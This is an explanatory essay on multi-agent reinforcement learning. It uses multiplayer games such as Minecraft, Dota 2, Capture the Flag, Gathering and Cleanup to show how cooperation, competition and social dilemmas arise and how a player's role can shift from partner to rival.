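# Mixed cooperation and competition in multiplayer games as a testbed for multi-agent reinforcement learning

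## Learning when the other players learn too

In the video game Minecraft, players dig up materials, make tools from them and build in a world of blocks that everyone on the server shares. Suppose two players wait together in a shelter at night, when monsters appear. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a night lasts 8 minutes 20 seconds, and players can skip it by sleeping only if everyone online is in bed at the same time, so each player needs the other to lie down. In the morning, both go down the same mine and compete for iron, because any iron one player takes is no longer available to the other.

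Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains two or more programs by trial and error in a shared environment. It is often tested in multiplayer games. In most of the games that made the field known, the rules fix who plays with whom before the game starts. The two Minecraft players have no such arrangement, and games like theirs are the ones that matter here.

### One learner

An agent is a program that observes a game, acts in it and receives rewards. A reward is a number that a researcher attaches to an event, such as +1 for getting a block of iron or −1 for dying. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training means letting the agent play and adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

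The quantity to maximise is the return, the total reward an agent collects over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, write the return from time step t as

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A diamond worth 10 that is twenty steps away adds about 1.2 to the return if γ is 0.9, and about 8.2 if γ is 0.99. As a rule of thumb the agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. In one experiment on Dota 2, a team game whose matches last around 45 minutes, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.99996, which at their agent's rate of play comes to roughly an hour. The choice matters for dealings between players too, since a favour often costs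 something now and pays off (if it does) much later.

### Several learners

Once a second learner enters the world, the standard model is the Markov game. Game theorists call it a stochastic game, and Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, where a state s is a complete description of the game at one moment;
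- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state s′ from the present state s and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), meaning the actions of all the players taken together;
- a reward function Rᵢ for each player i, which depends on s, a and s′;
- a discount factor γ, and a probability distribution over starting states.

The players act simultaneously. If π stands for all their policies together, player i's expected return from state s is

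Vᵢ^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ].

With n = 1 this is the Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent model. Garrido-Merchán points out that going from one player to several changes only two things, replacing the single action with a tuple of actions and the single reward with a reward for each player. The difficulty is in the superscript π. Each player has its own return, which depends on every player's policy, so training no longer has a single number to maximize.

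The definition also assumes that every player sees the whole state, but a player in a Minecraft tunnel sees only part of it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the partially observable Markov game, in which each player receives only its own observation.

Suppose that, at one time step in the mine, players 1 and 2 stand on either side of the last block of iron within reach. The state includes their positions, the block, the contents of both packs and the hour of the day. Player 1 observes the iron and player 2 behind it, but not what player 2 is carrying. Each policy maps its player's observation to a probability for each available action, such as digging or going back to mend the shelter door. Each agent draws an action from these probabilities without knowing what the other has drawn, and the game applies both actions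 at once. If only one player digs, that player gets the iron. If both dig, each gets it with probability 1/2. Whoever gets the iron receives a reward of +1, the other receives 0, and the next step begins from the new state.

Now let q be the probability that player 2 digs. On average, digging is worth 1 − q/2 to player 1, which is 0.6 when q is 0.8. If player 2 later learns to prefer mending the door, and q falls to 0.2, the same action in the same place is worth 0.9. The value rises only because player 2's policy has changed, since the rules and the iron are the same as before.

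### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

The definition does not specify how the players' reward functions are related. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) classify games by this relationship in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*.

In a cooperative game all players receive the same reward, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. A central planner choosing everyone's actions at once would face a single-agent problem, but agents that choose separately can do badly even though their interests are identical. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two agents and three actions each. The shared reward is 10 if both pick the first action, 6 if both pick the second, and 4 if both pick the third. If one picks the first and the other picks the second, the reward is −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While its partner is still choosing at random, an agent can expect −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second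 and 1.33 from the third. Both therefore learn to pick the third action, which avoids the risk of −20, and they receive 4 instead of 10.

In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. Theory is most helpful for these games. Shapley proved that a discounted two-player zero-sum game has a definite value, the return player 1 can guarantee against any opponent, and that a simple iterative procedure converges to it.

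General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards. Zhang and colleagues use the term for any game that is not zero-sum, which would include fully cooperative games. The narrower term "mixed-motive game" describes a game in which players' interests neither fully coincide nor fully conflict. The shelter and mine example is a mixed-motive game because both players benefit from a sound door, but only one can have the iron. Some mixed-motive games are also social dilemmas, where each player is tempted or afraid to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would.

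Theory offers much less for mixed-motive games. Fink and Takahashi showed in 1964 that a discounted general-sum game always has at least one equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. But a game may have several equilibria that pay the players differently, and the rewards don't determine which one to aim for. Garrido-Merchán also cites a 2005 result by Zinkevich and colleagues that no algorithm that derives stationary policies from learned action values alone can find the equilibria in general, because two games can have identical action values and different equilibria. I think this means that in practice "the best policy" has no meaning in a mixed-motive game until someone specifies the other players.

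Du and colleagues call the other players "co-players" in team and mixed-motive games, and reserve "opponent" for zero-sum games. Here, "co-player" means any other agent in the game, since a single term is easier when a partner can become a rival.

### Games that fix the sides

Team sports seem to involve both cooperation and competition. Du and colleagues place two-team contests in the mixed setting because players cooperate within a team and the teams compete. The best-known results in multi-agent reinforcement learning come from games like this.

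Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens and the game's points. In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. After practising for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents, two professional games testers won only 25% of games.

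In Dota 2 two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. The agent of Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public (the count includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned). Its reward function shows what fixed sides mean in practice. To make the game zero-sum between teams, the designers subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each player's own. Within the team they mixed individual and common reward with a parameter τ, which they named team spirit:

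rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what player i earned personally and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one player earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, the earner keeps it all when τ = 0. With τ = 0.3 the earner receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, and with τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. They wanted full sharing in the end, but found that a lower value early on gave each agent a clearer signal about its own actions.

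So a team game can have some rivalry within a team, at least during training, but the designers chose how much, and no setting of τ turns a teammate into an enemy. Li and colleagues class both Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a strategy game about destroying the other side's bases, as zero-sum between sides. Players never change sides within a match. In the Capture the Flag work, Jaderberg and colleagues drew teammates and opponents from the same population of 30 agents, so two agents could be teammates in one match and opponents in another.

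Players on the same team can have different task roles, meaning the jobs they do for the group. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, analysed another Capture the Flag game by overriding the human-readable concepts that each policy relied on and observing whose play suffered. The analysis showed that one agent on the red team defended its flag while the other attacked, though nobody had assigned them those roles.

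A sandbox game, which leaves players to set their own goals, has no teams unless someone adds them. Li and colleagues call Minecraft a mixed setting because players can cooperate on a building, compete for resources, and switch between the two. This describes how people play, but it doesn't automatically apply to agents, because Minecraft supplies no reward function and a researcher has to write one. If two agents both receive +1 for any iron either digs up, the game is cooperative. If each receives +1 only for its own iron, and both lose 5 when monsters break into the shelter, the game is mixed-motive. In the second version, agents have no team colours to identify partners, so each has to infer when its co-player is a partner from the situation, which may be quite different an hour later.

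### How agents train together

The simplest method is independent learning, which trains each agent on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that any single-agent algorithm can be used, and the Capture the Flag agents each learned in this way. According to Garrido-Merchán, the method is sound if all the co-players keep their policies fixed, because the remaining agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose rewards and transitions are averages over what the co-players do. The figure of 0.6 in the mine was such an average. When the co-players are learning too, the method loses this guarantee because the averages change over time, a problem called non-stationarity.

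Self-play means training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. The method automatically produces opponents of suitable strength, but Jaderberg and colleagues considered it potentially unstable, which is one reason they trained a population of agents instead. Returns can also be misleading, because they depend on how both players play. In a small zero-sum game that Garrido-Merchán works through, one fixed pair of policies gives the first player a return of 6.71, but only because the second player plays badly. The most the first player can guarantee is 4.74. Similarly, a good self-play return in a mixed-motive game may show only that an agent does well with copies of itself.

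Centralised training with decentralised execution uses information during training that the agents will lack when they play. Typically a second network, the critic, sees the full state and everyone's actions, and estimates how good those actions were. The policies learn from its estimates but use only their own observations, so the critic isn't needed after training. In the mine, the critic could see into both packs. This is the dominant approach to cooperative MARL according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and Li and colleagues found it the most common across the video games they reviewed, though work in Minecraft uses both this and fully separate training. Amato thinks it fits cooperative games most naturally, and that its use in mixed games depends on what information one assumes the agents can observe. That seems right, because teammates lose nothing by pooling what they know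 during training, but future rivals might not agree to do so.

Jaderberg and colleagues justified their work by noting that many agents in the real world learn independently and both cooperate and compete. Their game captured much of this, but it assigned every agent to a side. What can researchers learn from games in which the sides are not fixed, and what makes those games so difficult?

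## When sharing a resource becomes a social dilemma

A shared resource can put its users in a social dilemma when the amount available depends on how they use it. The two players in the mine can only divide the iron, because it doesn't grow back. But wood grows back if the players leave saplings standing, so what both of them do affects how much there is to divide.

### The grove

In this invented example, two players share a grove, and each either spares the saplings or cuts down every tree. The table shows how many logs each player gets, with player 1's number first.

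| | Player 2 spares | Player 2 fells |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 spares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 fells** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists would call sparing "cooperation" and felling "defection". They use four letters for what a player can get: R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. In the grove R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma if it meets all of these conditions:

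- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. In the grove, 3 > 1.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited. Here 3 > 0.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Here 6 > 4.
- Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both. Here 4 > 3 and 1 > 0.

The condition 2R > T + S is the least obvious. If a player who felled alone got 7 logs instead of 4, the players could take turns felling and average 3.5 logs each. Always sparing the trees would then no longer be the best they could do together.

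The grove has both greed and fear, so it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 spares with probability a and player 2 with probability b, player 1 can expect 1 + 3b − a logs. Sparing always leaves a player with one log fewer and the co-player with three more. A player who counts only its own logs will therefore fell everything, and two such players get 1 log each instead of the 3 they would each get if both spared.

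Greed and fear can also occur separately. If a lone feller gets only 2 logs, greed disappears and fear remains. This is a Stag Hunt, in which sparing is the better choice as long as the co-player spares more than half the time. If the original table is changed instead so that two fellers get nothing and a lone sparer gets 1 log, greed remains and fear disappears, which makes the game Chicken. A player does better to spare if the other is certain to fell, but each would prefer the other to spare.

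### From single choices to whole policies

Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Matrix* that cooperation can consist of a long sequence of small actions, with no single moment that separates it from defection. Minecraft, for example, has no single action for sparing saplings. A player walks, swings an axe, and stops or carries on. Players can also see what others are starting to do and respond before they finish.

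For this reason Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to policies. Their sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies with no member in common, ΠC for cooperation and ΠD for defection. Take one policy from each set, πC and πD, and write V₁(π₁, π₂; s) for player 1's expected return when the players follow π₁ and π₂ from state s. Then

R(s) = V₁(πC, πC; s)
P(s) = V₁(πD, πD; s)
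S(s) = V₁(πC, πD; s)
T(s) = V₁(πD, πC; s)

Player 2's returns mirror these. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which the four numbers meet the conditions above.

Nobody can work out these returns by hand in a game of any size, so researchers estimate them by simulation. The result is an empirical payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues obtain one as follows:

1. Train agents under conditions likely to make them cooperative, and others under conditions likely to make them defect.
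2. Put the resulting policies into ΠC and ΠD.
3. Draw one policy of each kind for each player, and play the pairings against each other for an episode.
4. Enter the returns in the matching cells, and repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
5. Check the averages against the conditions.

The finished matrix treats the game as if each player made one choice at the start, between a cooperative policy and a defecting one.

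### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried this on two small grid games, training each agent by independent learning.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and apples reappear some time after a player takes them. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits "tag" a player, removing it from the game for a while. Tagging earns no reward, so a player's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself. The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game.

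Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tag kept its victim out for longer. A longer time-out harms the player who is hit, but it gives the one who fired more time alone with the apples. When apples returned very quickly, a single agent couldn't collect them all anyway, so it had little reason to fire.

The cooperative policies used for the payoff matrix came from settings with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and the defecting policies came from settings with scarce apples and long time-outs. Most of the matrices that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. The fear arises because two aggressive players keep knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

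In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are in range. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or widening the radius led to more joint captures. The agents cooperated either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

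When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. The payoff matrices alone would not predict this difference, because both games can have a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix.

Their explanation is that the behaviour that is harder to learn differs between the games. An agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its co-player, but tagging requires aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination. Extra capacity helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder. The payoff matrix cannot show this difference in difficulty because it contains only the returns of trained policies. The explanation is plausible, though the experiment compared only two network sizes. It suggests that making agents more capable won't reliably make them more or less cooperative.

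Other changes had the same effect in both games. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, defected more. In Gathering this is probably because an agent benefits from tagging only afterwards, when it can collect apples without interference. Training on a larger store of past experience reduced defection because it gave agents more practice at dodging the beam in Gathering and at coordinating their hunt in Wolfpack.

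### Overuse and free riding

Apples in Gathering grow back no matter how many the players take, so nobody can ruin the supply. The grove can be depleted, though, and somebody has to spend time mending the shelter door. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses an older distinction that separates these two cases. The grove is a commons dilemma, in which each player is tempted to take a benefit that depletes something everyone shares. The door is a public-goods dilemma, in which each player must give something up to provide something everyone shares, and is tempted to leave that to the others.

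Many such games have more than two players, and a payoff table soon becomes unmanageable. Researchers use a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It has two curves: C(x), the average return of a cooperator when x of its co-players cooperate, and D(x), the average return of a defector in the same position. With N players, the conditions of Hughes and colleagues become:

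- C(N − 1) > D(0), so cooperation by all beats defection by all;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so cooperating with cooperators beats cooperating alone;
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), or when x is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), D(0), C(0) and D(1) are R, P, S and T, respectively. This version has no counterpart to the condition against taking turns.

#### A commons with twelve learners

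Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a commons in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. If more than four apples remain within two squares of an empty spot, a new one appears there with probability 0.1 per step. The probability drops to 0.05 with three or four apples nearby and 0.01 with one or two. With none, the spot stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also tag each other, which removes the tagged agent for 25 steps.

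A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but twelve agents learning together on a larger map did not at first. For about 900 episodes they wandered and apples stayed plentiful. Then every agent got better at finding apples, and they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they moved at random, and nearly all of them were worse off.

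After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to tag rivals with the beam, at first to keep them away from the last few apples, and later they did so when apples were more abundant. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the supply.

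Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons. That seems fair, but the commons recovered largely because conflict reduced the number of harvesters. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of one part of the map, kept the apples there healthy and earned more than they did, while they stripped the rest of the map. When all twelve could tag but walls made regions easy to defend, returns became more unequal. On one such map, where a region had denser apples, the first agent to learn how to keep rivals out stayed ahead of the others.

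#### A public good, and one willing cooperator

Hughes and colleagues designed Cleanup as a public goods game. Five agents collect apples in a field, but apples grow only if a separate body of water is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in it. Each episode starts with so much waste that nothing grows. Cleaning earns no reward. The cleaning beam is also short, so an agent has to leave the apples to use it (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*). As long as someone else cleans, an agent does better by staying in the field. Ordinary learning agents did poorly in both Cleanup and Harvest, a commons game much like that of Perolat and colleagues. That is why researchers test so many training methods on these two games.

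Recent work suggests that a lone cooperator's position is quite different in the two kinds of dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing language models on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which tools clear which waste. The models received a text description at each step and kept notes over five attempts at the same map, but they did not learn by reinforcement learning inside the game.

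In the cleaning game, when a team was five copies of one model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the attempts went on. This happened with nearly every model. In the orchard game, every such team exhausted the orchard. Guo and colleagues then put five different models together. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The apples kept growing, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the orchard, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and it wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The mixed team stripped the trees far sooner than an all-Claude team had.

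The Schelling diagrams fit this. In the orchard, defecting earned more reward however many co-players cooperated, so agents had both greed and fear as motives to defect. The cleaning game had greed but no fear, because a lone cleaner gets at least some apples while a group with no cleaners gets almost none. The cleaning game therefore resembles Chicken, and the orchard resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games differ because one agent can clean enough for some apples to grow, whereas one agent's restraint in the orchard leaves apples for others to take.

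The evidence is thin because Guo and colleagues used only three configurations of each game. Hertz and colleagues describe the original Cleanup as having both greed and fear, so the absence of fear may depend on the version of the game or the policies used.

### Who counts as a cooperator?

All these results depend on how the researchers classified policies as cooperative or defecting. Leibo and colleagues propose choosing a measure of behaviour, α, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and setting two thresholds, αc and αd. A policy is cooperative if its α is below αc and defecting if it is above αd. If the thresholds were 2 and 10 shots per hundred steps, a policy that fired 5 times per hundred steps would have no label.

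In practice researchers have used several methods:

- Leibo and colleagues went by the conditions under which they had trained each agent.
- Hughes and colleagues altered the game, preventing cooperators in Harvest from picking apples in sparse areas and taking away the defectors' ability to clean in Cleanup.
- For their Schelling diagrams, Guo and colleagues instructed a language model to care either about the whole group or only about its own score.
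- *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses a threshold tied to the resource: cooperators aim to harvest at the sustainable level, and defectors on average take more.

These methods could easily give different results for the same policy. An agent trained where apples are plentiful might be peaceful only because it has never encountered scarcity.

Whether tagging counts as defection depends on the game. In Gathering it is a natural sign of defection, but in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues it helped keep the apples growing. Late in the training of mixed groups in that game, agents that could tag earned more than those that could not, whatever the mix. The group did best with five agents that could tag and seven that could not. If not tagging were cooperation, universal cooperation would not be the best outcome for the group. In that game,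 it would probably be better to label agents by how often they empty a sparse patch.

#### Partial cooperation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, replace the two classes with a comparison in which one policy only has to be more cooperative than the other. They trained a selfish policy and a cooperative one, then blended them:

π_w = w × πC + (1 − w) × πD

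Here w is the weight on the cooperative policy's action probabilities, from 0 to 1. It is used only to rank policies by how cooperative they are, so a policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

They paired policies at eleven levels of w in Gathering and in a game with one apple and one pear, where each agent prefers a different fruit. Total reward rose as both agents became more cooperative, but at every level either agent could increase its own reward by becoming slightly less cooperative.

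The grove behaves the same way. If the "cooperative" policy spares with probability 0.6 and the "defecting" one with probability 0.3, the earlier formula gives R = 2.2, P = 1.6, S = 1.3 and T = 2.5, which is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any two different probabilities would also produce one. The choice of policies matters much more when a resource can collapse. If two policies both strip an orchard, one slightly faster than the other, R and P may be almost equal, and the researcher might miss the dilemma.

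*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does without labels and calls a Markov game a social dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1. The price of anarchy is the highest total return that any set of policies can achieve, divided by the total at an equilibrium, usually the worst one. For the grove it is 6/2 = 3. But computing it requires finding the equilibria, which is rarely possible when the policies are neural networks in a large game.

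#### Favours that nobody can return

An agent may also cooperate with one co-player and not with another. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each player a separate degree of cooperation towards each co-player. In its example game, four agents collect coloured coins in separate rooms. An agent receives a reward of 2 whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour, and loses 1 when it collects a coin of another colour.

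Suppose that each agent can reach only coins belonging to the next agent in a circle. If every agent collects one, each gains 2 and loses 1, for a net gain of 1. If one agent stops, it gets the full 2, and the agent it would have helped ends up with −1. That agent cannot retaliate directly, because it can neither help nor harm the one that stopped. A two-player definition cannot represent this situation, and a Schelling diagram that only counts cooperators does not show who helped whom.

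#### Unequal players

Leibo and colleagues' definition assumes that both players face the same payoffs. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give each player i its own Rᵢ, Pᵢ, Sᵢ and Tᵢ, and require every player's payoffs to meet the conditions. The dilemma is asymmetric if at least one of these four payoffs differs between two players in some state.

Their worked example has two prisoners, with payoffs in negative years of prison. The first gets −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, −3 for being exploited and 0 for exploiting the other. The second has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence, so the corresponding payoffs are −6, −7, −8 and −5. Both face a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the second prisoner exploits the first, the exploiter serves five years and the victim three, so comparing only the sentences would make the exploiter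 look like the victim. Demir and colleagues instead rescale each player's payoffs from 0 for that player's worst outcome to 1 for the best, which gives mutual cooperation a value of 0.67 for both.

In one asymmetric version of Harvest, five agents received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. Separate Schelling diagrams for the two groups showed that an agent in either group got more reward by defecting, so the game was still a dilemma. Ordinary independent learners overharvested, and the low-reward agents fired at others more often. Training methods that push agents towards equal returns can make this worse, because an agent that receives less per apple can narrow the gap by attacking one that receives more.

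Inequality can also end the dilemma. Suppose player 2 has a better axe, so that when both players fell everything, player 2 gets 3.5 logs and player 1 gets 0.5. Player 2 now prefers this outcome to the 3 logs from mutual sparing, so R > P fails for that player. The players' interests still partly overlap, since player 2 would rather have 3 logs than none, but mutual sparing is no longer better for both players than mutual felling. The payoffs also depend on the state where counting starts, so the game would change if player 2 found the axe on the way to the grove.

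## What it means for a player's role to shift

Suppose that player 2 finds the better axe on the way to the grove and now prefers mutual felling. A log is worth as much to each player as before, yet one could say that player 2's role has shifted from partner to rival. Li and colleagues use "role" in two senses within one review. In Rocket League, a football game played with cars, the roles are attacker, receiver and defender. In Minecraft, a player's role is whether it is collaborating or competing at the time. It helps to give the two senses different names, because a defender who moves up to attack changes role in the first sense but still wants the same side to win.

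### Four kinds of shift

A player changes task role when it takes on a different job within its group. Rocket League players swap jobs as the ball moves, and *On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the tactics of the game's three-player teams as rotation without fixed roles. Agents learned something similar in Roller Champions, a team sport on skates. According to *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), one agent would often carry the ball past two checkpoints and pass to a teammate waiting at the third. The first agent then went back to the goal to call for another pass or protect the teammate.

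One line of MARL research uses "role" in this sense. *ROMA* (2020) presents a method that automatically detects sub-tasks and encourages teammates to specialise in them, and compares the result to the division of labour. Some later methods, which *R3DM* (2025) reviews, tie each role to a fixed set of actions, while others reassign sub-tasks during the game. All of this research concerns teammates, who gain from each other's success whichever sub-task they are doing.

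An alignment shift, such as the one the axe caused, is a change in whether two players gain from helping or from opposing each other. Leibo and colleagues define payoffs state by state, so a game with a fixed reward function can be a social dilemma from some states and not from others. Their finding that scarcity made agents more aggressive fits this idea, but it doesn't show any agent shifting, since they trained separate agents for each level of scarcity.

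A co-player can also change strategy while everyone's incentives stay the same. In the mine, digging became worth more to player 1 when player 2 began to favor mending the door. Learning agents change the value of one another's actions in this way throughout training, and some tests deliberately include partners that switch strategy.

Finally, the reward function itself can change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, list revised specifications, varying supply and demand, and faulty sensors as possible causes. In their set-up, an outside function alters each reward before the agent receives it, and the alteration can vary between stretches of training. They are interested in changes that preserve greed and fear. For instance, doubling the reward for a log changes the grove's payoffs to R = 6, P = 2, T = 8 and S = 0. The game is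 still a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the alignment is unchanged.

Other reward changes do alter the alignment. If each player received 1 for every log that either of them collected, each would get 6 when both spare, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. Sparing would then be the better choice whatever the co-player did. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides a set of test environments built around this possibility, where users can switch between private, integrated and cooperative rewards while the underlying payoffs stay the same.

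Whether a change counts as an alignment shift or a reward change depends partly on what the state includes. For example, a village trader might pay less for wood as more of it comes in. If the state includes the trader's price, the players have moved the game into a new state under the same reward function, but if the state omits the price, the reward for selling a log seems to have changed. The term "reward change" is probably best kept for changes from outside the game, such as a researcher rewriting the rewards between training runs.

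### Three phases with the same rewards

In this invented example, two players face monsters at night, then spend the morning in the grove and the afternoon in the mine. The reward function never changes. A player receives 1 for each log, 4 for a diamond, and 1 for each crate of food it still has when the night ends.

At nightfall each player has four crates of food in the shelter, and can either guard the door or hide in the cellar with some of the food. If both guard, they keep everything. If only one guards, the monsters overrun that player, who loses all four crates, but the other has time to save three. If both hide, the monsters get in sooner and each player saves one crate.

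The grove works as before. In the mine, the players find a single diamond. They can agree to toss a coin for it, which gives each 2 on average. If one grabs it while the other is waiting for the toss, the one who grabs it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both grab it, chance determines who gets it, and each again gets 2 on average.

| Phase | Both cooperate | Only player 1 cooperates | Only player 2 cooperates | Both defect |
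|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night (guard or hide) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Grove (spare or fell) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Diamond (toss or grab) | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The night is a Stag Hunt and the grove is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The diamond is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the two rewards always add up to 4 and subtracting 2 from each would bring the total to zero. It isn't a social dilemma, because mutual defection gives the players the same rewards as mutual cooperation.

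Suppose the co-player cooperates. If the player cooperates in return at night, the player gains 1 and the co-player gains 4. In the grove, the player loses 1 and the co-player gains 3. At the diamond, the player loses 2 and the co-player gains 2. Within a day, under the same reward function, the same two players go from both benefiting when they help each other to having no reason to help.

Behaviour alone does not reliably show which kind of shift has taken place. If the co-player guards with probability p, guarding is worth 4p and hiding is worth 1 + 2p, so guarding is better only when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.8, guarding is worth 3.2 and hiding 2.6. If p drops to 0.3, guarding is worth 1.2 and hiding 1.6. A sensible player then abandons the door, which looks like a partner turning into a rival. But the payoff for each combination of actions has not changed, and both players would still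 rather guard together.

### How the phases affect each other

The table treats each phase separately, but players remember what happened. Suppose player 1 grabs the diamond, and player 2 responds by refusing to guard the door with player 1 again. Grabbing gains player 1 an extra 2 now. On a later night, both players hide and player 1 keeps one crate instead of four, a loss of 3. If q is the chance that such a night comes before the game ends, grabbing pays only if

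2 > 3q, or q < 2/3.

The contest for the diamond is zero-sum only if the players will never need each other again. Adding the later night's payoffs to the diamond's changes the game. If both players accept the toss, they later guard together, so R = 2 + 4q. If either player grabs, both later hide, so T = 4 + q, P = 2 + q and S = q. With q = 0.5, R = 4, T = 4.5, P = 2.5 and S = 0.5, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With q = 0.8, R = 5.2, T = 4.8, P = 2.8 and S = 0.8, which is a Stag Hunt. Greed, the incentive to grab when the other player accepts the toss (T > R), disappears at the threshold of q = 2/3.

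Pant and Yu would object to dividing the day into phases. They study "coopetition", a term from management research for firms that create value together while competing over who gets it. They write that cooperation and competition in such a relationship operate at the same time rather than alternating. The linked payoffs partly support this, because two players with a 50% chance of another night together are both rivals and partners when they find the diamond. Phases are still useful for describing how the currently available actions affect each player.

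The threshold also depends on whether player 2 carries out the threat to refuse. The threat is partly credible because if each player expects the other to hide, neither gains by guarding alone. But both would gain 3 by making up. If player 2 refuses with probability r, grabbing is worthwhile when qr < 2/3, so a partner who forgives more than a third of the time can't deter a grab even when another night is certain.

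If the night is twenty steps away, discounting with γ = 0.99 raises the threshold from 0.67 to about 0.82. With γ = 0.9, the later loss counts for only about 0.36, so grabbing is always the better choice. Here, unlike in Gathering, the loss from aggression comes later, so giving more weight to the future should make agents less aggressive.

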